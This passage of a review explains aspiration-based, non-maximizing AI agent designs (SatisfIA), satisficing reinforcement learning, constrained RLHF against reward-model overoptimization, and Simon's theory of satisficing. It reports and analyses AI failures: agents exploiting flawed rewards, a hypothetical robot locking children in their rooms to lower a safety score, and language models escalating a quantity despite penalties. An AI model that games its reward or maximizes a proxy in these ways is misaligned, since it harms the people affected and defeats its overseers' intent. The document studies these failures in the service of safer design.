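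This criterion can account for dangers that nobody has written down, if people avoid them. It is least useful where nobody has done anything similar, which may often be the case for a powerful agent. An agent that copies people is also no safer than they are.

### Why the designers don't minimize a safety score

The designers refuse to combine the several criteria into one safety score and take the action with the lowest loss, because they may have forgotten some aspect of safety. The combined score would then be another misspecified objective, with all the dangers that led them to reject maximization.

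They suggest a softmin choice instead. The agent chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(−β · L(a)), where L is the combined loss and β determines how strongly the loss counts. With β = 0 the agent ignores the loss, and with a very large β it almost always chooses the action with the lowest loss. In the single-metric algorithm, the agent draws the under-achieving and over-achieving candidates independently in this way.

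Dima and colleagues argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions can by itself be a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the options above a given quantile of some base distribution, relies on the same idea. The argument holds only if harmful actions are rare among those that meet the target, and the mathematics does not guarantee this.

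The designers propose choosing β by fixing the odds between the most and least likely actions. They set β = η/(L_max − L_min), which makes the best action e^η times as likely as the worst. Somebody still has to choose η, and odds that sound safe may not be. Suppose there is one safe action and 1,000 bad ones, and the safe action is 100 times as likely as each bad one. The agent then picks a bad action with probability 10/11. Even with only one bad action at the same odds, an agent that faces the choice 100 times has about a 63% chance of taking it at least once.

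Filters handle this better. The agent could first discard every action whose loss on one criterion is more than a tenth of the way from the lowest to the highest value. It could then filter the rest by a second criterion and use softmin only at the end. In the example, the first filter would remove all 1,000 bad actions. But a filter removes actions outright, so it can also discard the only safe action if the criterion assigns it too high a loss.

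The way of combining criteria matters too. In a simple sum, a very good value on one criterion can make up for a terrible value on another. The designers borrow a formula from economics that limits such trade-offs. If each loss L_i lies between 0 and 1 and the weights b_i add up to 1, the combined loss is

L = 1 − [Σ b_i · (1 − L_i)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

For ρ = 1 this is the weighted average, and as ρ goes to minus infinity it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria, and one action has losses of 0 and 0.9 while another has 0.5 on both. With ρ = 1 the first action is better, with a combined loss of 0.45 against 0.5. With ρ = −1 the combined losses are 0.82 and 0.5, so the second is better. No theorem determines the right ρ, so whoever chooses it must judge how much of one kind of risk is worth accepting to reduce another.

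### Whether the problem has moved into the safety score

Disordering potential shows how strictly minimizing a safety criterion could go wrong. The term −log P(s′ | s, a) includes all unpredictability in the world, whoever causes it. Small children make a household hard to predict, and a robot could lower the potential considerably by locking them in their rooms. A softmin robot would not always do this, but it would do it more often than a robot that ignored the criterion.

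So the original problem returns in the safety score. Softmin limits how far the agent exploits a mistake in the score, but it equally limits how much the agent benefits when the score is right. Raising β increases both the exploitation and the benefit. The designers recommend enough randomness, but they can't determine how much is enough without knowing how wrong the score is.

This problem is smaller than it is for a maximizer, though. A maximizer with a bad objective keeps looking for ways to increase it, whereas here the score only affects the choice among actions that serve a limited task. If there are several harmless ways to bring home four apples, the agent may find one even with a mediocre score. Designers can also reuse a general score for many tasks, which gives them more chances to discover its faults before someone relies on it. These advantages shrink when the task leaves room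 for great harm, as managing the climate does.

The project's ban on maximizing a proxy for utility doesn't apply to divergence from a default policy, because that divergence is a property of the agent's policy. Terminal state distance, however, depends on what happens to the world, so an agent that strictly minimized it as a stand-in for what people value would come very close to breaking the ban. For such criteria, the randomness keeps the design consistent with the ban.

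In Heitzig and Potham's later work on human power, the agent's objective is a score that it softly maximizes, so the quality of the score matters even more. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove that certain requirements limit the score to particular mathematical forms and restrict its parameters. Critics can examine these requirements one at a time, which is harder with a score built by intuition. A missing requirement would still lead to a wrong score. The same concern applies to the criteria for limiting the agent's own power that the designers offer in reply to critics.

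### Evidence that the criteria reduce harm

No published experiment seems to show that any of the farsighted criteria makes an agent less harmful. Dima and colleagues derive the equations for variance, disordering potential and divergence from a default policy, but their numerical experiments are about finding reference policies. Their video shows a single run and doesn't compare criteria. The public description of *Code for ADT2024 paper* contains no results either.

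In its call for collaborators, *SatisfIA*, the project announced plans to run such tests in simulated environments such as the AI safety gridworlds, which are small grids for studying unsafe behaviour. The team wanted to form hypotheses about safety and prove them, disprove them or support them with numerical evidence. The SatisfIA website describes the same aim but reports no outcome.

The designers also promised blog posts on farsighted criteria and on environments for testing them. As of January 2026, the index of the series, also called *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, listed five posts, but neither of these. A test may exist in a student's thesis or a volunteer's notebook. The only one the project has published is the week of apples, a hand calculation in which two deliberately simple criteria failed.

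A convincing experiment would compare three agents that have the same targets and differ only in how they choose their candidates. One would choose at random, another by one-step criteria and the third by farsighted criteria. The environment would have to contain harms that neither the metrics nor the criteria cover, since otherwise the test would only show that an agent avoids what its designers told it to avoid. Adding a maximizer with the same criteria as penalties would show whether the target itself contributes anything.

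The nearest evidence is in AI Safety Camp's report on its 2025 projects, which describes a team that compared ways of limiting how strongly an agent optimizes a flawed proxy. The usual method maximizes the proxy while penalizing divergence from a reference policy. The team developed practical variants of quantilization, which outperformed this method in both settings the team tried, one with many steps and one resembling language model training. The result supports the idea that the form of soft choice matters, but those agents pursued a proxy and had no target to meet. The team also found it hard to devise settings with a suitable reference policy, and the default-policy criterion would need one for every task.

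## Learned versions and other systems that aim at a target

The planners need a correct world model, which few real tasks provide. The project's first agents had no model and learned by trial and error. Other researchers have also built systems that pursue a target. Some of these stop at the target, while others still maximize one quantity and use thresholds for the rest.

### Teaching Q-learning to aim

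In Q-learning, an agent learns from experience how valuable each action is. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return, meaning the sum of all later rewards, with a discount factor γ that can give distant rewards less weight. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. DQN uses a neural network instead of a table of values, so it can also estimate values for states it has never visited.

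In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, Dumas (2023) used the same methods but aimed for a chosen expected return instead of the highest one. The target is two-sided because the researcher Stuart Armstrong had warned that a satisficer could reach a one-sided goal by turning itself into a maximizer.

Dumas began with a number λ between 0 and 1, the local relative aspiration. In every state, the agent aims for the value that lies a fraction λ of the way from its worst action to its best:

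min Q(s, a) + λ · [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)].

If no action has exactly this value, the agent randomizes between the actions with the nearest values above and below it. The same expression, applied to the next state, replaces the maximum in the learning rule. With λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with λ = 0 the agent seeks the lowest return. Another intern proved that the value estimates converge for every λ.

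λ alone doesn't determine the return. Suppose an agent can stop with nothing or go on to a second choice, where it can take 20 points or none. At the second choice it aims for 20λ. The first choice is therefore between 0 and 20λ, so the agent goes on with probability λ and its expected return is λ · 20λ = 20λ². A designer who sets λ = 1/2, hoping for half the maximum, gets 5 points instead of 10. Getting 10 would require a λ of about 0.71, and in a more complex environment nobody could find the right number without studying the environment first. Setting λ < 1 ensures only that the agent doesn't quite maximize. Dumas notes that it might still come close enough to exploit faults in the reward.

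### From subtraction to rescaling

Dumas therefore gave the agent an aspiration for the whole task, which it had to update after every step. The simplest rule, the hard update, subtracts the reward just received:

new aspiration = (old aspiration − r)/γ.

This rule fails when the agent gets more than its target by luck. In Dumas's example, the target is 10 and there is no discounting. Half the time, the agent gets 15 points. Its new aspiration is −5, which it can't reach, so it ends with 15. The other half of the time, it gets 1 point, aims for 9 more and ends with 10. The average is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have to end with a total of 5 in the unlucky case, but the rule subtracts only the points the agent received and doesn't account for what it might have received.

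Aspiration rescaling, which the planners later adopted, does account for it. A planner can calculate the ends of the feasible range from the transition probabilities, but Dumas's agent doesn't know those, so it learns two more value functions alongside Q. Q_high(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a, then the best action in the next step, and then follows its usual policy. Q_low(s, a) is the same with the worst action in the next step. The agent then rescales as the planners do, using Q_low(s, a) and Q_high(s, a) as the ends of the action's interval and Q(s, a) in place of the action-aspiration. Dumas proved that the aspirations then average out correctly if all three value functions are exact.

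### Results in three small environments

Dumas tested the neural-network versions in three environments, with rewards scaled so that the best policy earns 1. The reported returns are averages over ten training runs with 100 evaluations each.

- In the iterated bandit, named after slot machines, the agent chooses one of several arms in each round, and each arm pays a fixed average amount plus noise.
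- In the boat race, the agent moves around a small grid. It earns 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 point for any other move.
- In the empty grid, the agent has to find a goal square. It earns nothing until it gets there, and then up to 1 point, depending on how quickly it arrived.

With a fixed λ, the return was proportional to λ in the bandit, where no choice affects later rounds. In the boat race it grew roughly with the square of λ, as in the 20-point example. The curve for the empty grid looked similar but noisy, and it dropped at λ = 1, where the agent is an ordinary DQN. DQN was itself unstable in this environment, and Dumas had no time to tune it, so some of the trouble there came from the underlying learner rather than the aspirations.

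When Dumas gave the agents targets for the whole task, the hard update produced more stable results than rescaling, despite its flaw. Dumas also tried mixtures of the two rules, testing each setting with ten different targets. Only mixtures close to the hard update performed well. Under rescaling, bad value estimates early in training led to bad strategies, and as the agent explored less, it could not move away from a policy that missed the target.

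In the bandit, low estimates also made the agent too pessimistic about what it could still earn. Dumas corrected the formula, but then the agent began its episodes by maximizing, overshot the target, and learned to avoid rewards towards the end to bring its return back down. Its average return eventually came close to the target, but this is a poor way to get there if the danger lies in maximizing.

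Near the end of the internship, Dumas tried training two bounding policies separately, one with a low λ and one with a high λ, and deriving the agent's behaviour from their value functions. In the bandit and the boat race, both policies had settled after 100,000 steps, but their value estimates were still too low and rescaling did badly. After a million steps, rescaling matched the hard update. The method still performed poorly in the empty grid. Dumas suspected the low-λ policy had learned to stay in the top-left corner while the high-λ policy went to the exit, so neither gained much experience of the states the other visited. Dumas did not have time to test this.

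Dumas concluded that the algorithms weren't yet stable enough to replace their maximizing counterparts. The experiments measured only whether the agents reached the target return. Although the work was meant to find out whether a lower target prevents reward hacking, the experiments couldn't test this because none of them included a true utility separate from the reward.

### Why a target needs better estimates than a maximum

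A maximizer only has to rank its actions correctly. Suppose two actions are worth 3 and 6, but the agent estimates them at 1 and 2. A maximizer still picks the right one. An agent with a target of 4 should pick the better action with probability 1/3. But because it underestimates both actions, it expects to get at most 2, so it always picks the better action, as a maximizer would, and gets 6.

When the errors are smaller, the agent misses its target by less. If the estimates are 2 and 5, each too low by 1, the agent picks the better action with probability 2/3 and earns 5 on average instead of its target of 4. The maximizer is again unaffected. Estimates often start near zero, so when rewards are positive, a half-trained agent of this kind is likely to overshoot its target.

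The hard update tolerates estimation errors better because it uses the rewards the agent actually receives. An agent that has earned too much early on can stop collecting, if the environment allows it. Rescaling relies at every step on three sets of estimates, which depend on one another and on the policy. This fits the experiments, where rescaling caught up only once the bounding policies had accurate values.

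### Models prompted with a return

Decision Transformers don't use value estimates. A Decision Transformer is a neural network that learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given the present state and the return that the episode went on to achieve. The user enters a desired return, and the network produces the actions that usually went with such returns. If the user enters a middling return, the network imitates episodes that achieved one. This makes the target two-sided, although users can also ask for the highest return in the data.

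The method can fail when returns depend on luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a choice among three actions. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The third is a gamble that never returns exactly 1. If the recorded episodes contain each action equally often, a third of the episodes that returned 1 came from the second action. A network asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 ≈ −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the episodes that returned 1 include only the second action's wins and none of its losses.

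Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such a network reliably achieves a goal only if the fact that an episode reached the goal gives no information about how lucky the episode was. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups. During training, another network learns to predict what the environment will do next, and ESPER changes the grouping whenever the group labels improve that prediction. The labels then reflect what the agent did rather than its luck. ESPER replaces each episode's return with its group's average return and trains the policy on these averages.

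One study compared the best average performance, out of a maximum of 1, of three methods on tasks that involve chance. CQL is a strong conventional method that learns values from recorded data.

| Task | Prompted with a return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

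The table is about high scores, but ESPER also brought the achieved return much closer to the requested one. A user of ESPER requests an expected return, which is what an aspiration is. Dima and colleagues describe ordinary Decision Transformers as having this goal too, but the gambling example shows that they can miss it badly. Both versions copy any harmful habits in the recorded episodes, and they have little data to guide them when someone requests a return that no recorded behaviour achieves.

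### Target sets, target distributions and thresholds in games

A 2019 method by Miryoosefi and colleagues for reinforcement learning with convex constraints is the most similar to the multi-metric planner. It has almost the same goal, which is to get the vector of expected discounted rewards into a given convex set. It repeatedly trains an ordinary maximizing learner, each time on a different weighted sum of the rewards, and adjusts the weights to move the average towards the set. The result is a lottery over the policies from all these rounds. The system as a whole stops at a target, but it does so with a lottery over maximizers, the kind of lottery that the SatisfIA designers want to avoid. According to Dima and colleagues, the method also seems to need up to the order of 1/ε² learning rounds for an error below ε, so reducing the error to a tenth could take a hundred times as many rounds.

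Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, replaces the target value with a target probability distribution over the observations the agent should receive, such as tea temperatures clustered around 75 °C. The agent chooses actions that should make its actual observations match this distribution. This is a real target because more heat is not better, but the agent still searches for the closest possible match. Dima and colleagues consider such goals too general for formally studying many questions about aspirations, and a single target return too restrictive for many applications, so they use convex sets, which are between the two in generality.

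Targets can also change how agents treat one another. *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals* (Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi, 2023) describes a game between two players, here called Ann and Bob. Ann can take a small prize at once or pass the turn to Bob. Bob can then collect one point per turn for as long as he likes, or stop, which gives Ann a large prize. All rewards lose value over time. If Bob maximizes, he never stops, because another turn always adds something, however small. Ann foresees this and takes the small prize, so Bob gets nothing.

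Suppose the small prize is worth 1, the large one is worth 100, and rewards halve in value every turn. If 0.9 points are enough for Bob, he can collect 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 ≈ 0.94 and then stop. Ann's large prize is then still worth 100/32 ≈ 3.1, so both do better than under maximization.

Bob's goal permits this outcome but doesn't require it, since collecting points forever would also satisfy him. Rajasekaran and colleagues also study agents with several thresholds that try to meet as many as possible. They describe these goals as an approximation to optimization, and an agent with many closely spaced thresholds has little reason to stop at any one of them. Their main results are algorithms for finding stable combinations of strategies. The algorithms need only polynomial memory when the discount factor is a whole number. Rajasekaran and colleagues take the agents' goals as given and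 don't address whether those goals are good proxies for what people want.

### Satisficing as a way to maximize

Much machine learning research uses "satisficing" in a different sense. In *Sat-EnQ* (2025), a group of small networks first learns under a rule that limits how fast their value estimates can grow. A larger network then takes over what they have learned and continues with a standard maximizing algorithm. The method eliminated catastrophic training failures, which affected half of the ordinary DQN runs, but the final agent is a maximizer. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does consider agents that deliberately give up the optimum, but they do so because finding it in a large environment would take too much exploration, not to avoid harm.

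### Language models with rewards that stop

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by training a reward model on human judgements and then training the language model to score highly on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs in use. Language models are therefore an obvious place to try aiming for a target score instead of the highest possible one.

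Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, did so with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Instead of human ratings, they used an average of several other measures of text quality and diversity. As either reward increased, this average first rose and then fell, and they call the turning point the proxy point. It shifted when they considered both rewards together, because the two are correlated.

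They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while bringing each reward exactly to its proxy point. During training, the weight of each reward rose when the reward was below this target and could become negative when it was above, which pushed the reward back down. In another version, each reward only had to be at least as high as its target.

Both versions scored better in evaluation than standard training, over five runs each. The exact version was slightly ahead at the end, possibly because the intent reward in the other version kept rising past its proxy point. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The exact version was also more stable than standard training when both ran three times as long.

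Of the language model methods here, the exact version comes closest to an aspiration-based agent. It maximizes closeness to the original model, but this would not violate SatisfIA's ban because it concerns only the policy. It also resembles the proposal to keep an agent near a default policy.

The main weakness is that someone has to know where to set the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues found them by consulting the evaluation score, and they acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true objective, including a variant that searches for the targets during a single training run. The experiments covered only one small model and two rewards, neither of them the kind of reward model that developers use for chatbots. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to such a reward model as a baseline, and chose the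 most cautious of several estimated proxy points.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds while a trained model generates text. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the method estimates how the complete reply would score on several reward models. It then picks tokens to maximize the main reward, usually helpfulness, minus a penalty for departing from the original model, while keeping the expected scores on the other rewards above fixed thresholds. In one test, it beat the best earlier method by 22.3 percentage points in how often GPT-4 judged its replies at least as helpful, while respecting a threshold for harmlessness.

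The method, which the paper calls satisficing, is a maximizer with constraints, because it sets no level at which helpfulness is good enough. The thresholds also don't rule out harmful replies. The one for harmlessness came from an experiment in which GPT-4 judged over 90% of replies above a certain score to be harmless, so several in a hundred could still be harmful. The thresholds also apply to averages, so individual replies can fall below them.

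### Telling a language model to stop

It would be simpler to state the target in the prompt. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The tasks imitate homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as temperature within a healthy range. The model must keep a number near a target while random changes push the number up and down. At each of 100 steps, the model chooses how much to add. It earns one point per unit added and loses ten points for every unit of deviation once the number is more than 10 away from the target.

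Both models mostly succeeded when they had one number to control, but with two independent numbers they often began well and then increased one of them without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first number within a few units of its target of 100 while the second rose to almost 11,000 above its target. Near the end, the model was adding 325 units in a step, which earned 325 points against a penalty of about 110,000. Doing nothing would have scored far better, so the model wasn't exploiting a badly designed reward.

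Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have continued the pattern of their own earlier answers or fallen back on a habit of maximizing, but the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The evidence is also limited because there were ten runs per model and task, some runs succeeded throughout, and the paper presents selected failures instead of failure rates. The results can't show whether the much stronger models released since then fail in the same way.

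*SimulCost* (2026) tests language models on choosing settings for physics simulations, where every attempt uses computing time. The models sometimes misjudged when a result was good enough. In some cases, a model found an adequate setting early but kept looking for the optimal one, although its instructions said that every attempt added to the total computing time. In others, a model accepted the first setting that seemed to work and missed settings that needed less computing time.

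### From a known world to a trained network

SatisfIA's planners don't have this problem, because the rule for stopping is part of the program. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large trained networks with no separate decision rule that a programmer could change.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* treats writing as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the result of adding a token is certain. With a limit on length, this process is finite and no state occurs twice, so it formally meets the conditions of the planners' guarantee. But it is too large for the planners in practice, because their preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. When a model also browses websites or deals with people, nobody can write down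 the transition probabilities either.

In complex environments, the planners could do only part of the work. Dima and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which a higher level divides a large task into subtasks and passes each one down as an aspiration set, so the lower levels face smaller problems. They note that this works even if the overall goal is to maximize something, but the dangers of maximizing then remain at the top level.

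The other proposal is to learn the reference policies. An agent could estimate their expected Totals with a method such as expected SARSA, instead of calculating them backwards from the final states. Expected SARSA works like Q-learning but replaces the value of the best next action with the average value over the actions that the policy would take. It learns from sample experience without needing transition probabilities, and a neural network can store the results. The agent would then use the learned values to choose its actions and update its aspirations as before.

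If the conjecture about the search for reference policies is correct, the number of learning rounds would be proportional to the number of metrics. Dima and colleagues contrast this with the 1/ε² rounds of the 2019 method, but the comparison is slightly generous to their own method, because each of its rounds would also have to produce accurate values. Farsighted safety criteria would need another round of learning. Some criteria, such as disordering potential, depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent would have to learn those too.

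The proposal revives Dumas's last variant, in which the bounding policies were independent of the target. That makes learning more stable, and people can change the target without retraining the agent. But the agent still needs accurate values. If it aims halfway between reference values of 3 and 6, it expects 4.5, but if the upper value is really 8, it gets 5.5 on average. The planners' guarantee would therefore hold only approximately, with an error that depends on how well the agent has learned. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest the approach is viable, but they give no figures.

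## How much the designs take from mid-century aspiration levels

Psychologists began studying people's levels of aspiration around 1930. In the 1950s Simon based satisficing on this idea, to explain how people decide when they can't work out the best option. The SatisfIA designers adopted both terms but apply them to machines that can work out the best option and are not supposed to choose it.

### Levels of aspiration in Lewin's circle

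In 1930 Ferdinand Hoppe, a student of the psychologist Kurt Lewin in Berlin, published a study of success and failure. Hoppe gave people puzzles and small tests of skill, and inferred from their remarks and behaviour what result they were trying to reach. The same score could please one person and disappoint another, because each judged it against a personal level of aspiration. That level usually rose after a success and fell after a failure.

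In 1935 the American psychologist Jerome Frank made the level of aspiration easier to measure by defining it as the performance that someone explicitly undertakes to reach next in a familiar task, knowing how the last attempt went. Experimenters could ask people for a target score before each attempt and compare it with the actual score. Lewin observed that successful people typically set their next goal a little above their last result, so their level of aspiration rises steadily.

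Other members of the circle asked what determines the level of aspiration. Festinger's 1940 master's thesis at the University of Iowa, where Lewin was then teaching, examined the three possible influences named in its title, *Wish, expectation and group performance as factors influencing level of aspiration*. By 1942 Festinger had a theory of choice in which, as Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen summarize it, people weigh the attraction of an outcome by their expectation that it will occur.

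Suppose someone tossing rings at a peg can stand at one of three distances. Success is worth 1 from nearby, 4 from the middle distance and 10 from far away, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.9, 2 and 1, so the person chooses the middle distance. (The full theory also counts the unpleasantness of failing.) On this account, people set their level of aspiration by coming very close to maximizing expected value, and only afterwards judge results by whether they reach that level. Simon kept the idea that people judge results against an aspiration level, but mostly dropped this explanation of how they set it.

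### Simon's house seller

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that the standard theory of rational choice demands too much of people. It requires them to put a definite value on every possible outcome and to know which outcomes, or which probabilities, go with each option. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations in situations of any complexity.

Herbert Simon proposed replacing a full scale of values with a payoff that is 1 if an outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. His example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. He wrote that psychologists would put this boundary at the aspiration level, while economists would put it at the price where the seller doesn't mind whether the sale happens.

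An obvious objection is that the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon didn't deny this, but replied that offers may come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also argued that if each extra dollar matters less than the last, a payoff with two values may be a reasonable approximation to the seller's real preferences. In both replies he accepted that more money is better, whereas the SatisfIA designers don't assume that higher values of their metrics are better.

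The two-valued payoff greatly reduces calculation. The chooser first identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action that can lead only to those outcomes. Simon tried this on two chess positions. Looking ahead sixteen moves, eight by each player, would normally involve about 10²⁴ lines of play. By looking only for a clearly winning line, he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

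A chooser who sees options one after another takes the first satisfactory one. The seller's choice therefore depends on the order of the offers. For the chess player, Simon admitted that nobody had a theory of the order in which people consider moves, so nobody could predict which good move they would choose. He did not try to explain this choice because he was studying how people find an adequate option at all. But the SatisfIA designers rest much of their case for safety on how the agent chooses among adequate options.

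Simon also let the aspiration level change. As "a vague principle", he suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A rising level leaves fewer satisfactory options, and a falling one eventually makes some option satisfactory. A chooser that finds no satisfactory option can also look for new ones. Simon called an organism more persistent the more it does this instead of lowering its level.

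A payoff can have several components. Simon complained that the classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, without any common unit for the four. Under Simon's rule, a payoff is satisfactory if each component V_i reaches its own level k_i. This requires no exchange rate between climate and salary, but a surplus in one component can't make up for a shortfall in another. A job that pays double what the person asked for fails if it is slightly less pleasant than the minimum. The sloped target sets of the SatisfIA planner do allow such trade-offs.

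Simon used the word "satisfice" in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, published in a psychology journal in 1956, but not in his 1955 paper. He imagined an organism that needs food, can see only a short distance and wanders at random until it sees something to eat. Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, each move brings 1,000 new points into view, and the organism can make 97 moves before it starves. Its chance of finding nothing is about 0.006%, although it never compares one path with another. An organism with several needs looks for a path that satisfies all of them at some specified level. Simon concluded that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize.'"

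### Different reasons for stopping short

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon traced satisficing to the aspiration-level theories of "Lewin and others". He said satisficing was important because it showed how people could choose with reasonable amounts of calculation and very incomplete information. In his account, they stopped at a good enough option because finding the best one was impossible or would take too much effort.

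The SatisfIA designers stop short of maximizing because they think the best-scoring option may be dangerous. More computing power strengthens this reason, whereas it weakens Simon's. In the glossary of their introductory post, they describe satisficing as emphasizing practicality and efficiency, and call their own work roughly related to it but largely complementary. They want their algorithms to be fast, but they treat speed as a requirement rather than the purpose of the design.

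The two positions share the premise that nobody has the utility function that maximizing requires. Simon's decision makers have no consistent way to compare unlike things, and the SatisfIA designers doubt that anyone can write human welfare down as a function. The positions differ on what happens if someone supplies a function anyway. For Simon, the worst result is a calculation nobody can finish or a solution to an oversimplified problem, whereas the SatisfIA designers think an agent may finish the calculation and act on the result.

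Simon noticed that people put measurable stand-ins in place of their real goals. In 1934–35 he studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two bodies agreed about the purpose of the programme but kept quarrelling over money. One saw a playground as a green space to maintain, the other as a place where children play under guidance, and neither could measure what an extra dollar would achieve. Simon regarded such subgoals as an ordinary way of making an intractable problem manageable, although he added that self-interest could influence them. His account of the playgrounds does not include the danger of pursuing a subgoal too well, which is central to SatisfIA.

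The difference in purpose also limits what the later research on satisficing can contribute. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of this research in economics, psychology and management. It finds that satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing when the probabilities are known (risk), but can be highly effective when they are not (uncertainty). The SatisfIA planners have all the transition probabilities, so they satisfice under the conditions where the survey finds it typically inferior. Their uncertainty is about whether the metric reflects what people want. Evidence that simple rules do well in an unpredictable world therefore doesn't show that target ranges protect people from a badly chosen metric.

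### What counts as reaching the level

Simon's goals set a minimum but no maximum. His formal definition would allow a maximum, because the chooser can assign a payoff of 1 to any outcomes they like. A tea drinker, for example, could assign it only to temperatures between 70 and 80 °C. That upper limit would reflect a dislike of very hot tea, whereas the SatisfIA designs set upper limits even on quantities that people might be glad to have more of, to keep the agent away from extreme actions.

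A larger difference is that Simon's chooser looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, whereas a SatisfIA agent only needs the average outcome to be satisfactory. Suppose the household regards three apples as enough. Under Simon's rule, the robot has to walk to the market, because a late bus would leave it with nothing. If the goal is at least three apples in expectation, the robot may take the bus, since buying two packs whenever the bus is on time gives an average of four apples.

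Simon's rule also excludes the gamble between 10 degrees of cooling and 12 degrees of warming, which a SatisfIA target for the average temperature would permit. He had noticed people's dislike of such bets when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options offered and tried to invent safer ones.

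Simon's older rule is stricter, but it is often impossible to follow, because no action qualifies if every action has some small chance of a bad outcome. Simon said that his rule guarantees neither that a solution exists nor that there is only one. A target for the average outcome can be met whenever it lies within the feasible range. The SatisfIA designers can therefore prove that their target will be met, but only on average, so individual outcomes can still be bad.

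### Who sets the level, and what moves it

In the psychological experiments and in Simon's papers, people set their own aspiration levels. A SatisfIA agent gets its initial aspiration from a user and adjusts it during the task so that the new aspirations average out to the original target. The robot that takes the bus aims higher after arriving in time and lower after missing the market. This resembles the adjustment Simon described, but the robot starts its next errand with whatever target the household gives it.

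An aspiration level that learns from experience can lead an agent to act like a maximizer. Imagine a robot that buys apples at the market every week. Its level starts at three apples, rises by one after each success and falls by one after each failure. In the first week it buys one pack of three. Over the next three weeks its level is four, five and then six, so it buys two packs each time. In the fifth week the level reaches seven, which is more than the market can provide. From then on the level alternates between six and seven, and at least every other week the robot does exactly what a maximizer would do.

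Simon saw this possibility and didn't mind it. In his Nobel lecture, he suggested that choosing with levels that adapt might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice once the costs of search are included. That would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to avoid the optimum. Accordingly, the SatisfIA glossary's entry on using adaptive aspirations as a means to maximize reward states that the project does not assume this. The designers fix the target from outside, which removes the upward drift that Lewin and Simon both described but makes the agent's moderation depend on the people who set the target.

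### Computing the optimum in order to avoid it

In an appendix, Simon calculated the best acceptance price for a house seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers. (The calculation is in the 1955 paper, although the Nobel lecture places it in the 1956 one.) The best acceptance price today equals the expected sale price if the house doesn't sell today and the seller chooses well from tomorrow on. If the seller accepts any offer on a fixed last day, one can calculate all the prices backwards from that day.

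Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the seller accepts anything and expects $15,000, so that is the acceptance price for the second day. A seller who reaches the second day therefore expects (18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000)/3 = $16,000, and this is the acceptance price for the first day.

The SatisfIA planner uses the same backward calculation to find the highest expected Total it can reach. Simon included the calculation to show that the seller would have to know practically the whole distribution of offers for every later day. He thought real sellers start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations". He considered this good enough for a wide range of practical purposes.

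The new planner thus does the work that Simon's idea avoids. Simon's chooser needs less computation because it never finds out what the optimum is. The single-metric planner computes the best and worst policies before aiming somewhere between them. In chess, it would have to work through all the positions that can arise. The version for several metrics can use more moderate reference policies, but it still has to evaluate each of them throughout the world model.

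In his Nobel lecture, Simon distinguished two ways of handling an overly complex problem. One can find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and neither is better in general. He had used the first method to plan a factory's production, assuming that all costs were quadratic. This assumption makes the best rule easy to compute, and the rule depends only on the expected values of future sales, not on how widely sales may vary. Computationally, the SatisfIA planners belong with this first method, since they require a finite world with known probabilities in which extremes can be calculated exactly. They add a decision to avoid those extremes.

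### Blackwell and the steering of averages

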